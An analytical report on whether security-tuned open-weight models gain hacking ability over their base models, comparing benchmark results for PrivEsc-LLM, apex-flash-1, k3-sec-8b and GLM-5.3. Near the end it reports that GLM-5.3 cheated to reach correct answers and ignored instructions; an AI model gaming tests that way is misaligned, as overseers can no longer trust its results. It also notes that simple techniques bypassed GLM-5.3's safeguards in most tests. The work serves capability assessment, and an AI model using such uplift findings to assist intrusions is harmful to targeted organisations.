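Test questions can also get into the training data. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-Primus-Reasoning on worked answers to CTIBench questions, and left CTIBench out of their own evaluation of the model. Weerawardhena and colleagues found exact matches in that training data for 83.1% of the benchmark's vulnerability-classification items. Alibaba's comparison still includes the model's CTIBench scores, which are probably too high. For MiST, Ovadia and colleagues removed vulnerability records that appear in the tests, and any training example that shared a run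 of thirteen words with a test question. They acknowledge that paraphrased questions could have remained in the training data.

CyberMetric is a useful check because the untuned 8-billion-parameter models already answer more than 80% of its questions correctly in these teams' tests, so they can't be having much trouble with the format. Five of the six teams used some version of CyberMetric, and the changes they found at this size ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.0. High scores leave less room for improvement, but one would still expect larger gains if specialist training had greatly widened what these models know.

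### Rewritten text compared with raw text

Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of training texts has fewer of these problems because both models started from the same raw Qwen checkpoint and then received the same supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on rewritten documents scored higher than the one trained on a larger raw corpus, which held about 2.4 billion tokens and combined MiST's source documents with the text Trend Micro had collected for Llama-Primus.

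The raw corpus contained the same source documents, so missing facts don't explain the difference. Restating each document in several ways, including as explanations and short questions with answers, may have made the facts easier to learn. But a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did the rewriting and may have added facts that weren't in the documents. The Trend Micro text may also have diluted the better sources. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

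Two other teams found similar effects. Suryanto and colleagues trained one model on 11.7 billion tokens of mostly security-related web text and another on a hand-picked collection of fewer than a billion tokens. The web text raised the raw Qwen model's average score by 1.85 points, and the smaller collection raised it by 3.64. Using both raised it by 3.75, only 0.11 points more than the smaller collection alone.

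Levi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different versions of their examples. The original examples raised its score by 3.41 points. Versions that another model had expanded, using formats designed by experts and evidence from web searches, raised it by 7.49 points. If the same holds for material about attacks, a shortage of text would do little to hinder an attacker.

### Defensive tests and tests that bear on attack

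Most of the large gains are on defensive tasks. In CTIBench's classification task, the model reads the description of a known vulnerability and names the underlying type of weakness. All six models in the first table improved on it, by 8.7 points for Llama-Primus, 13.4 for Foundation-Sec and 20 to 23 for the four built on Qwen3-8B. In other CTIBench tasks, the model rates a vulnerability's severity or identifies the attack techniques described in a threat report. CyberPal's tests also include choosing suitable ways to detect and block an attack.

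Analysts need to rate the severity of flaws and name their categories to sort through thousands of reports. An attacker might use severity ratings to choose among known flaws, but exploiting a flaw takes much more than naming its category.

CyberMetric and SecEval cover penetration testing among many other subjects, while RedSage's benchmark has a separate category for offensive skills. A model wrote that category's questions from penetration-testing reports, tutorials and similar material. The raw Qwen3-8B scored 88.23% in this category, and RedSage-8B-Base scored 88.72%. This half-point gain is very small, especially since RedSage had trained on the documents behind the questions. The finished version of RedSage scored 2.9 points higher than the finished Qwen3-8B.

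DeepHat-V1-7B, the uncensored model formerly called WhiteRabbitNeo, scored 85.07% on the same offensive questions. Qwen3-8B scored 86.16% with no specialist training. DeepHat is based on an older Qwen model, so this is another case of a newer general model catching up with a specialist. An attacker might still prefer DeepHat because it refuses fewer requests.

PrimeVul is probably the MiST test most relevant to attackers. It pairs functions that contain a real vulnerability with repaired versions, and the model has to tell which is which, a skill defenders also need. Ovadia and colleagues found that MiST-8B scored 10% when it answered directly, compared with 2% for its base model, Qwen3-8B. When both models reasoned step by step, MiST's lead shrank to two points, 15% to 13%, and both scores are very low.

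### Whether a written score predicts hands-on success

CTFKnow contains 1,996 multiple-choice questions based on more than 700 hacking competitions. GPT-4o answered 87.83% of them correctly but solved only 19.5% of actual competition tasks, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the second figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

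Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found a similar gap with several models. Success levelled off at about 70% on written tests of knowledge, but was between 20% and 40% in exercises where an agent must attack its opponents' systems while defending its own, and 22% on robotic targets. Matching the model well with its harness improved results in the attack-and-defence exercises by up to 2.6 times, an effect that written tests would not measure.

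Written scores may still have predictive value despite these gaps, since an easy test and a hard one can rank models in the same order. The levelling-off is a more serious problem, because models with nearly equal written scores may differ by a factor of two in practice. A 4-point gain on a written test therefore gives an attacker, or anyone assessing one, little idea of what to expect in a real network.

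The best evidence would be scores for a derivative and its base model on both written and practical tests. The teams behind the six models mostly tested question answering and analysis, and Alibaba postponed its agent tests until it has a larger model. Levi and colleagues included a test closer to daily work, in which the model reads a real threat report and chooses the matching attack technique. CyberPal's 8-billion-parameter version gained 4.25 points on this test, compared with 14.44 on the main tests.

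A model's written knowledge of security could still help an attacker who trains it further. Ovadia and colleagues gave MiST-8B and Qwen3-8B the same reinforcement learning on three security tasks, and MiST was more accurate at every checkpoint. Fine-tuning on PrimeVul's training examples also improved MiST more than Qwen. All the tasks were written and had answers that software could check, so it is uncertain whether this advantage would carry over to a model learning to break into systems.

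## Scores on hands-on hacking tests

Hands-on tests resemble an attacker's work more than written tests do, but they take more effort to set up, so those run on specialized derivatives tend to be small. The security company Cantina used 60 tasks, a university team in Vienna used 12 and a hobbyist used 10.

### Cantina's apex-flash-1

In October 2026 Cantina and its partner Yeta Labs released apex-flash-1, an open-weight model for finding vulnerabilities in software. They made it from Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash by reinforcement learning. According to Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), the test used 20 vulnerability cases that the builders had kept out of training. Each case appeared in three variants, which differed in how much guidance the model got and whether it could read the program's source code. The models had one attempt at each of the resulting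 60 tasks. (AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and no person reads them before publication, though a second model checks the sources.)

| Model | Tasks solved | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (base) | 36 | 60.0% | $4.56 | $0.13 |
| apex-flash-1 | 40 | 66.7% | $2.38 | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43 | 71.7% | $74.68 | $1.74 |

The model apex-flash-1 solved 4 more tasks than its base, GLM-5.3-Flash, a gain of 6.7 points. Claude Opus 5 is a reasonable frontier baseline, since it ranked first of 30 models in the October 2026 update of the US contractor Booz Allen's index of hacking ability (2026). Claude Opus 5 solved 7 more tasks than GLM-5.3-Flash, so apex-flash-1 closed 57% of the gap.

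Chance could easily produce a difference of four tasks. A rough 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true gains that fit the result reasonably well, is (in percentage points):

$$6.7 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{66.7 \times 33.3}{60} + \frac{60 \times 40}{60}} \approx 6.7 \pm 17.2$$

The true gain could therefore be anywhere from about −10 to +24 points. This formula treats the two results as separate samples, but both models tried the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison can be more precise. In the most favourable case for Cantina, apex-flash-1 solved every task its base model solved, plus four others. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all four differing tasks would favour the same model one time in eight.

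The 60 tasks also provide less evidence than 60 unrelated ones would, because a model that can find a vulnerability in one variant will probably do better on the other two. If all three variants always gave the same result, there would be only 20 independent results, and the interval would widen to about −23 to +36 points.

The share of the gap closed is even less certain. It would be 83% if apex-flash-1 had solved one more task and Opus 5 one fewer, and 38% if apex-flash-1 had solved one fewer and Opus 5 one more.

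The savings are much larger than the gain in tasks solved. apex-flash-1 cost about half as much per solved task as its base model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and about a twenty-ninth as much as Opus 5. It is the same size as its base model, so it presumably used far fewer tokens. But GLM-5.3-Flash was already cheap. One Opus 5 run costs as much as 16 GLM-5.3-Flash runs, and an attacker who could check which reported flaws were real might find more of them with the 16 runs.

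GLM-5.3-Flash was also already good at carrying out attacks. Booz Allen gave it 70 for attack execution, while the highest score for an American model was 86. Anyone who downloads it and has the hardware to run it therefore has most of what apex-flash-1 offers. The model has 321.3 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, although only 18 billion are active at a time.

Cisco says its much smaller Antares models, which also look for flaws in code, outperform "Gemini and GPT-class systems" at a far lower cost (Constantin, 2026, *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*). This claim compares Antares with other companies' models, not with Antares's own base model.

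### PrivEsc-LLM

A team at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, measured a much larger gain on a narrower task. In *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to perform privilege escalation on Linux. This is the stage of an attack when an intruder with an ordinary user account gains full control of the machine. The resulting model, PrivEsc-LLM, runs on a single consumer graphics card.

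The test has 12 scenarios, each a small simulated machine with a well-documented weakness such as a leaked password or a badly set permission. Every model tried each scenario ten times. The main score is the percentage of a model's 120 runs in which it gained control of the machine within 20 rounds, each a single call to the model. Normann and colleagues published their first results in March 2026 and revised them in November, after retraining the model.

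| Results | Qwen3-4B (base) | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 42.5% | 80.8% | 95.8% | 97.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 40.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% | 100% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The gain over the base model was 53.3 points in March and 52.5 in November, which closed 97% and 89% of the gap. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for more than 70% of the gain both times. In March, the base model failed every attempt at four scenarios, but with supervised fine-tuning alone it succeeded in seven to ten out of ten attempts at each.

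In March, PrivEsc-LLM scored within 1.7 points of Opus 4.6, but both models were close to the maximum, so the test could not show how much better Opus 4.6 might be on harder machines. All three of Opus 4.6's failures happened because truncated command output hid a password the model needed.

An attacker could also do nearly as well using a model with no specialist training. DeepSeek V3.2, a general-purpose open-weight model, succeeded in 65.8% of runs within 20 rounds and 94.2% within 60. Qwen3-4B gained much less from the extra rounds, reaching only 49%. Training made a very small model about as reliable as a large one that has more time. This would matter to an attacker who had to work quickly or had no access to large computers, but it isn't a new ability.

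PrivEsc-LLM is cheap to train and run. In the March version, training cost about $269, and each successful privilege escalation cost about half a cent, compared with 62 cents for Opus 4.6. In the November version, the reinforcement learning took about 11.5 hours on four data-centre chips, and PrivEsc-LLM succeeded within five rounds 78.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4.7.

Normann and colleagues trained the model on randomly generated machines and excluded the passwords, file locations and exact solutions used in the 12 scenarios, so it couldn't just memorize the test. But ten of the scenarios involve kinds of weakness the model had practised on, and they withheld only one kind entirely.

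The two versions gave very different results on this withheld weakness. In March, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in nine of ten attempts, which the team took as a sign that its skill transferred to unfamiliar problems. In November it succeeded in two of ten, the same as the untuned Qwen3-4B in March, and those eight failures were its only ones in the whole test. The team used the same two stages of training both times, but the skill apparently did not transfer in November. One scenario is too little evidence to count on such transfer, and the team has not tested PrivEsc-LLM on any other kind of security task.

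The base model might also have done better with different instructions. In the March version, the team gave every model the same prompt and did not adjust it for any of them. A better prompt is unlikely to add 50 points to the base model's score, but it could add some.

### A hobbyist's model and its ten tasks

The developer bebrws offers k3-sec-8b, an attack and defence agent made from Qwen3-8B, on Hugging Face. Unlike most hobbyists, bebrws tested the base model as well as the new one. bebrws ran each model three times in a small artificial lab with five attack tasks and five defence tasks, so each had 15 attack trials and 15 defence trials.

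| Model | Test date | Attack trials passed | Defence trials passed | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 31 July 2026 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| k3-sec-8b, version 6 | 31 July 2026 | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| k3-sec-8b, a variant of version 7 | 2 August 2026 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Foundation-Sec-1.1-8B-Instruct | 2 August 2026 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

In August, k3-sec-8b passed 9 of 15 attack trials and Cisco's Foundation-Sec passed 5. Qwen3-8B, the free model that k3-sec-8b was tuned from, had passed 12 two days earlier. The August runs used compressed copies of k3-sec-8b and Foundation-Sec, which may have lowered their scores, although bebrws thinks the effect on hands-on tasks was slight. If that is right, k3-sec-8b was better than Foundation-Sec at these trials but worse than Qwen3-8B.

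The July comparison is more favourable, with version 6 passing 27 of 30 trials, three more than its base model. However, the developer's version history gives version 6 an average of 7 out of 10, equivalent to 21 of 30 trials, which would put it below the base model. Versions 1 to 3 all scored below the base model. Version 8, the newest, averages 8 out of 10, the same as Qwen3-8B. It passed every attack trial but did worse on defence.

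bebrws also built the training data around the test. After each round, the developer looked at which tasks the model had failed and generated new examples of those skills for the next version, leaving out the exact answers. The method plainly worked on some tasks. One attack task that the base model failed in all three runs became a reliable success after extra training on that skill. But a perfect attack score on five tasks is weak evidence of skill at a sixth.

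The hands-on test is more useful as a check on scores from written tests. On a multiple-choice quiz, k3-sec-8b answered 43 of 45 questions correctly and Foundation-Sec answered all 45, but Foundation-Sec passed only 8 of the 30 hands-on trials. A version of RedSage passed 16 trials in the same lab, eight fewer than its base model, Qwen3-8B. Training a model to answer security questions may have made it worse at using tools, though the lab is too small to settle this.

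### Agents trained on hacking competitions

Other teams have trained agents on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. These challenges suit training because software can immediately check whether the agent has the right text. Evaluators use similar challenges when they tune models for harm.

Mayoral-Vilches summarizes several of these projects. Cyber-Zero used a model to write imagined records of agents solving challenges, based on contestants' published accounts of their solutions, and trained on 9,464 of these records. Mayoral-Vilches reports a gain of 13.1 points over baseline models on three collections of challenges, but it is unclear whether this is an average or the best result. A follow-up, CTF-Dojo, used only 486 records, but they came from real attempts in working environments.

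Another team used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on Random-Crypto, a set of cryptographic challenges. The share of challenges it solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 0.35 to 0.88. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have risen from about 5% to 23%. That is still a large improvement for an attacker who can keep trying, though it is less useful to one whose first failed attempt might alert the target.

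Several of the other scores have no base-model score to compare them with. Pentest-R1 solved 24.2% of AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing tasks, and 15.0% of Cybench. Hackphyr won 94% of its games in simple scenarios on a simulated network. xOffense, built on Qwen3-32B, completed 79.17% of subtasks on two penetration-testing benchmarks. But xOffense combines several agents with security tools, so its score reflects both the training and the harness.

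Pentest-R1's score on Cybench is three times the 5% that Kindo reported for the open version of WhiteRabbitNeo V3. But the two teams may have used different harnesses and numbers of attempts, so the gap doesn't establish that Pentest-R1 is better at hacking.

### How much a harness can add

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 general-purpose models, each in sole control of an attacking machine. The models issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. The overall score averages a score for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software and a score for how far the model got in taking over a defended company network. Claude Mythos scored 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked fifteenth with 13. Booz Allen then connected Sonnet 5 to an attack harness and found that it "rivaled" Mythos.

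The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as a 67-point gap closed by the harness. Booz Allen did not publish a score for Sonnet 5 with the harness, so the evidence does not show that the whole gap closed. The harness may have helped mainly with the network attack, where the original scores were 27 and 86. Even rivalling Mythos on that part alone would be a larger improvement than any derivative in this area has shown over its base model.

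The index calls for caution, partly because Booz Allen launched it alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, as The Next Web notes. The company also writes that models of all kinds did almost perfectly at finding a planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 have a vulnerability score of 0. The harness result therefore suggests that the effect can be very large, but it isn't a reliable measurement of its size.

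Sonnet 5 is a closed model, and Booz Allen did not test any open-weight model with an optimized harness, but others have. Iozzo found in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder programs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. The security company NSFOCUS reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2, running in the company's own harness, succeeded on 93.63% of one level of CyberGym, in which the system gets a short description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. NSFOCUS had built its attack specialists' working methods into the harness, so the score reflects their expertise as well as the model's ability.

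Small models also benefit from changes to the harness and prompts. Earlier studies had found that small open-weight models succeed at only 8 to 16% of standard privilege-escalation tasks. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, studied why and tried five such changes, without training any model. Techniques that made the model reflect on its progress helped most. The models struggled mainly to find the weakness and had less trouble exploiting it. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open-weight model used for reference, reached 83%.

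Normann and colleagues ran PrivEsc-LLM and its base model, Qwen3-4B, in the same harness, but they had trained PrivEsc-LLM with exactly the tools used in the test, while Qwen3-4B had no earlier exposure to them. Some of the 53-point gain may come from familiarity with the tools. Running PrivEsc-LLM in a second harness would help show how much. An attacker who trained a model would still keep the matching harness and get the full benefit of using the two together.

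Comparing a derivative's score with that of a frontier model that refused would also make the derivative look closer to the frontier than it is. OpenAI's general-purpose frontier model refused when Booz Allen told it to attack stealthily, while the cyber-tuned version carried out the same task. In the October update, Booz Allen marked the models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, that refused to carry out attacks without special authorization from their developers.

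### Narrow gains and broad ones

PrivEsc-LLM's large gain is in one stage of an attack. Booz Allen divides an intrusion into seven stages, from scanning the target to taking control of the whole network, and privilege escalation is the fifth. If an agent had a 50% chance at each of the other six stages and needed to pass all seven, it would complete 0.7% of its attacks with Qwen3-4B's 42.5% success rate at privilege escalation. With PrivEsc-LLM's 95.8%, it would complete 1.5%, which is more than double but still means that nearly all its attacks would fail.

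A skilled human who can handle the other six stages would get much more out of the same model. A narrow derivative is therefore much more useful to people who already know how to attack a network than to a novice who hopes the model will do everything.

Measuring a broad gain requires a test that covers the whole sequence of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company. PrivEsc-LLM, apex-flash-1 and k3-sec-8b all have scores on the kinds of task their builders trained them for, but testing each of them alongside its base model on an attack like this would be far more informative.

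Booz Allen's first index suggests that some derivatives would have to improve a lot on their base models to score well. Qwen3.6-35B, apparently the base model for the hobbyist derivative CyberStrike, scored 9. It got into the network but no further, and it scored zero for vulnerability research. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model for which Booz Allen mentions no dedicated security training, scored 37.

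The clearest sign of a broader gain comes from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. The two models share the same underlying base, and Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 matched Opus across all the programs in his bug-finding test. He concludes that post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, matters more than architecture. Z.ai could presumably spend far more on that stage than a hobbyist or a university team, and it was improving a general-purpose model.

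Attackers might still build a system with broad skills from narrow parts. Normann and colleagues suggest that one base model could use a separate small add-on for each stage of an attack, so that learning a new skill would not erase an old one. Attackers would then not need a single training method that improved every skill at once. But each add-on would need practice tasks whose outcome software can check. PrivEsc-LLM failed eight times on the one withheld weakness, which suggests that an attacker might have to prepare such tasks for every kind of weakness the system was likely to meet.

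## Comparison with newer general-purpose models

An attacker who wants a better hacking model can train one or wait for the next general-purpose open-weight model. Waiting costs nothing, and newer general-purpose models have often scored higher than security-tuned ones on written tests. The untuned Qwen3-8B, for example, beat Llama-Primus in two of three comparisons. In 2026, the newer general-purpose models had an even larger advantage on hands-on tests.

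### Ten weeks from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and planned to publish the weights (the model's trained parameters) two weeks later. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement to later training on the same base model and compares the two models on three security tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Frontier baseline | Share of the gap closed |
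|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 111% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 56% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 293 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 36% |

The leading models now score so close together on CyberGym that the 111% means little. GLM-5.3 is still well behind on the other two tests, which require working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen attribute the 83.8% and 78.0% figures to Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, but Z.ai's model card lists them under Fable 5.

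If a team had trained GLM-5.2 further in June and raised its ExploitBench score from 24% to 40%, the team would have had the best open-weight model on that test for about ten weeks, until GLM-5.3, which scores 54%, became available to download. The gain in this example is 16 points, whereas apex-flash-1 gained 6.7 points over its base model on Cantina's own test.

Another general-purpose model had already overtaken GLM-5.2 by then. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench in a joint evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest US models reached step 28.5 on average.

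### How evaluators calculate a lag in months

Evaluators often express the distance between open and closed models as a lag:

$$\text{lag} = \text{release date of the open model} - \text{release date of the closed model it matches}$$

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, which each model attempted five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short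 tasks.

The range doesn't fit every leading open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier in hacking. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks its set-up slightly underestimates their abilities.

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks before it looks for a match. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

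$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. This method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests. CAISI used this scale to match GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of about four months.

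The method assumes that hacking is a single ability, but AISI's results suggest it isn't, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

A model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the model it matched, but frontier models had improved sharply during those months. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would improve as sharply.

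GLM-5.3 largely repeated that result on exploit tests within weeks. Still, the research group Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2 on most tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scores at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses an index that Epoch AI first built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing.

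The jump itself may explain the longer lag. If GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview on the index, its lag would have been about four months. A model that scores slightly below Mythos Preview is instead compared with the leading models from before April, such as Opus 4.6 from February, so a small shortfall can add two months to the lag.

Lyptus Research measures a model's ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can complete. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, and that the length of task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

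An attacker could make up for an open model's weaker performance by spending more on tokens. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's allowance from two million to ten million tokens, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the usual rate of progress, an increase that large would take about ten months. If open models benefit equally from a larger allowance, an attacker who paid for five times as many tokens could do more than someone using the best closed model with the smaller allowance.

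### GLM-5.3 in other organizations' tests

In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Chance could easily account for the difference. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's lead runs from about −3 to +6 percentage points. The interval would be wider if the models made repeated attempts at the same flaws.

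Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed it on September 17 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from the UK's AISI, nearly reached the opposite conclusion. It ran ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which use known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On the first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the tasks. It changed three harness settings, which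 mostly concerned how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, and ran both GLM models again.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks on which it reached the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

Most of GLM-5.3's apparent weakness came from the harness. Its corrected score of 8.34 is 52% of the maximum, which is fairly consistent with Z.ai's own figure of 54% and CAISI's of about 61%. The Japanese institute gave the model only one attempt at each task, whereas Z.ai combined the results of three runs and CAISI took the best of three.

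On October 2, the Japanese institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month. Official reassurance about open models can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the protections of a complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on complete browsers, using the period between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on the same additional flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, so the six successes are weaker evidence than six independent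 ones would be.

The $1,000 figure also excludes most of the spending. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They spent about the same on Google Chrome, which GLM-5.3 failed to compromise. An attacker would probably have to pay for some of that preparation too.

The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting a scenario as completed after one success is generous, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

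*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and sometimes cheated to get correct answers. An attacker might not care how a model gets into a network, but would care if it ignored an order to stay hidden.

### Whether Z.ai trained the skill directly

Sources disagree about where GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from. In its card, Z.ai calls the skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up later training. KrASIA reports that co-founder Tang Jie described the model as "built to code". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments.

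Z.ai's scores offer some support for the emergent account, because GLM-5.3 improved in many areas besides security. Its score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on the programming test DeepSWE, and from 26.2 to 48.2 on AutomationBench.

The comparison with Kimi K3 suggests, by contrast, that coding practice alone does not determine how well a model writes exploits. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, slightly above GLM-5.3, and the two were practically level on Terminal Bench 2.1. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

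The difference is similar on ExploitGym, though its time limits favour GLM-5.3 because it generates text faster. Z.ai reports 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 can write about as much in six hours as GLM-5.3 can in two. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, and Kimi K3 solved 70 in six.

Z.ai most likely included security exercises in a much larger programme of software training, which would make both accounts partly true. If the security exercises produced most of the gain, a well-funded group could try to copy it with another open model. If general coding practice produced most of it, attackers can, without doing anything themselves, expect each new coding model to be better at hacking.

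### The two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

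Two weeks is much shorter than a lag of several months. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai's partners had far less time to do anything similar before attackers could download GLM-5.3.

Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider they used refused it, so they didn't need to try to bypass any safeguards.

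### GPT-5.6-Cyber and specializing a frontier model

When OpenAI specializes its own frontier models for security work, as it did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, it starts with a much stronger model than someone who trains an open one. Z.ai reports that the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 76.5% on ExploitBench, 22 points above GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also require organizations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws, so an attacker can't simply download them.

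Any lead that GPT-5.6-Cyber has over GPT-5.6 could come from greater skill or from fewer refusals, which were OpenAI's main aim in the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. CAISI tested the closed models GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the developers' external filters switched off, although the models could still refuse on their own. Testing GPT-5.6 the same way would help to separate the two effects. If it still trailed GPT-5.6-Cyber on tasks that neither model refused, the remaining difference would be a gain in skill.

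### When an attacker would still specialize

Attackers who can wait for a very large new model and can run it gain little from specializing an old one. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. Attackers without rented or stolen computing power would have to use a hosting service, which could monitor their requests. PrivEsc-LLM runs on one consumer graphics card, so specializing is clearly worthwhile for privilege escalation with limited hardware.

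Attackers can also wait for a new model and then train it on examples they already have. Few people seem to do this publicly with the largest models. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month but listed only three fine-tuned versions, compared with 37 compressed ones.

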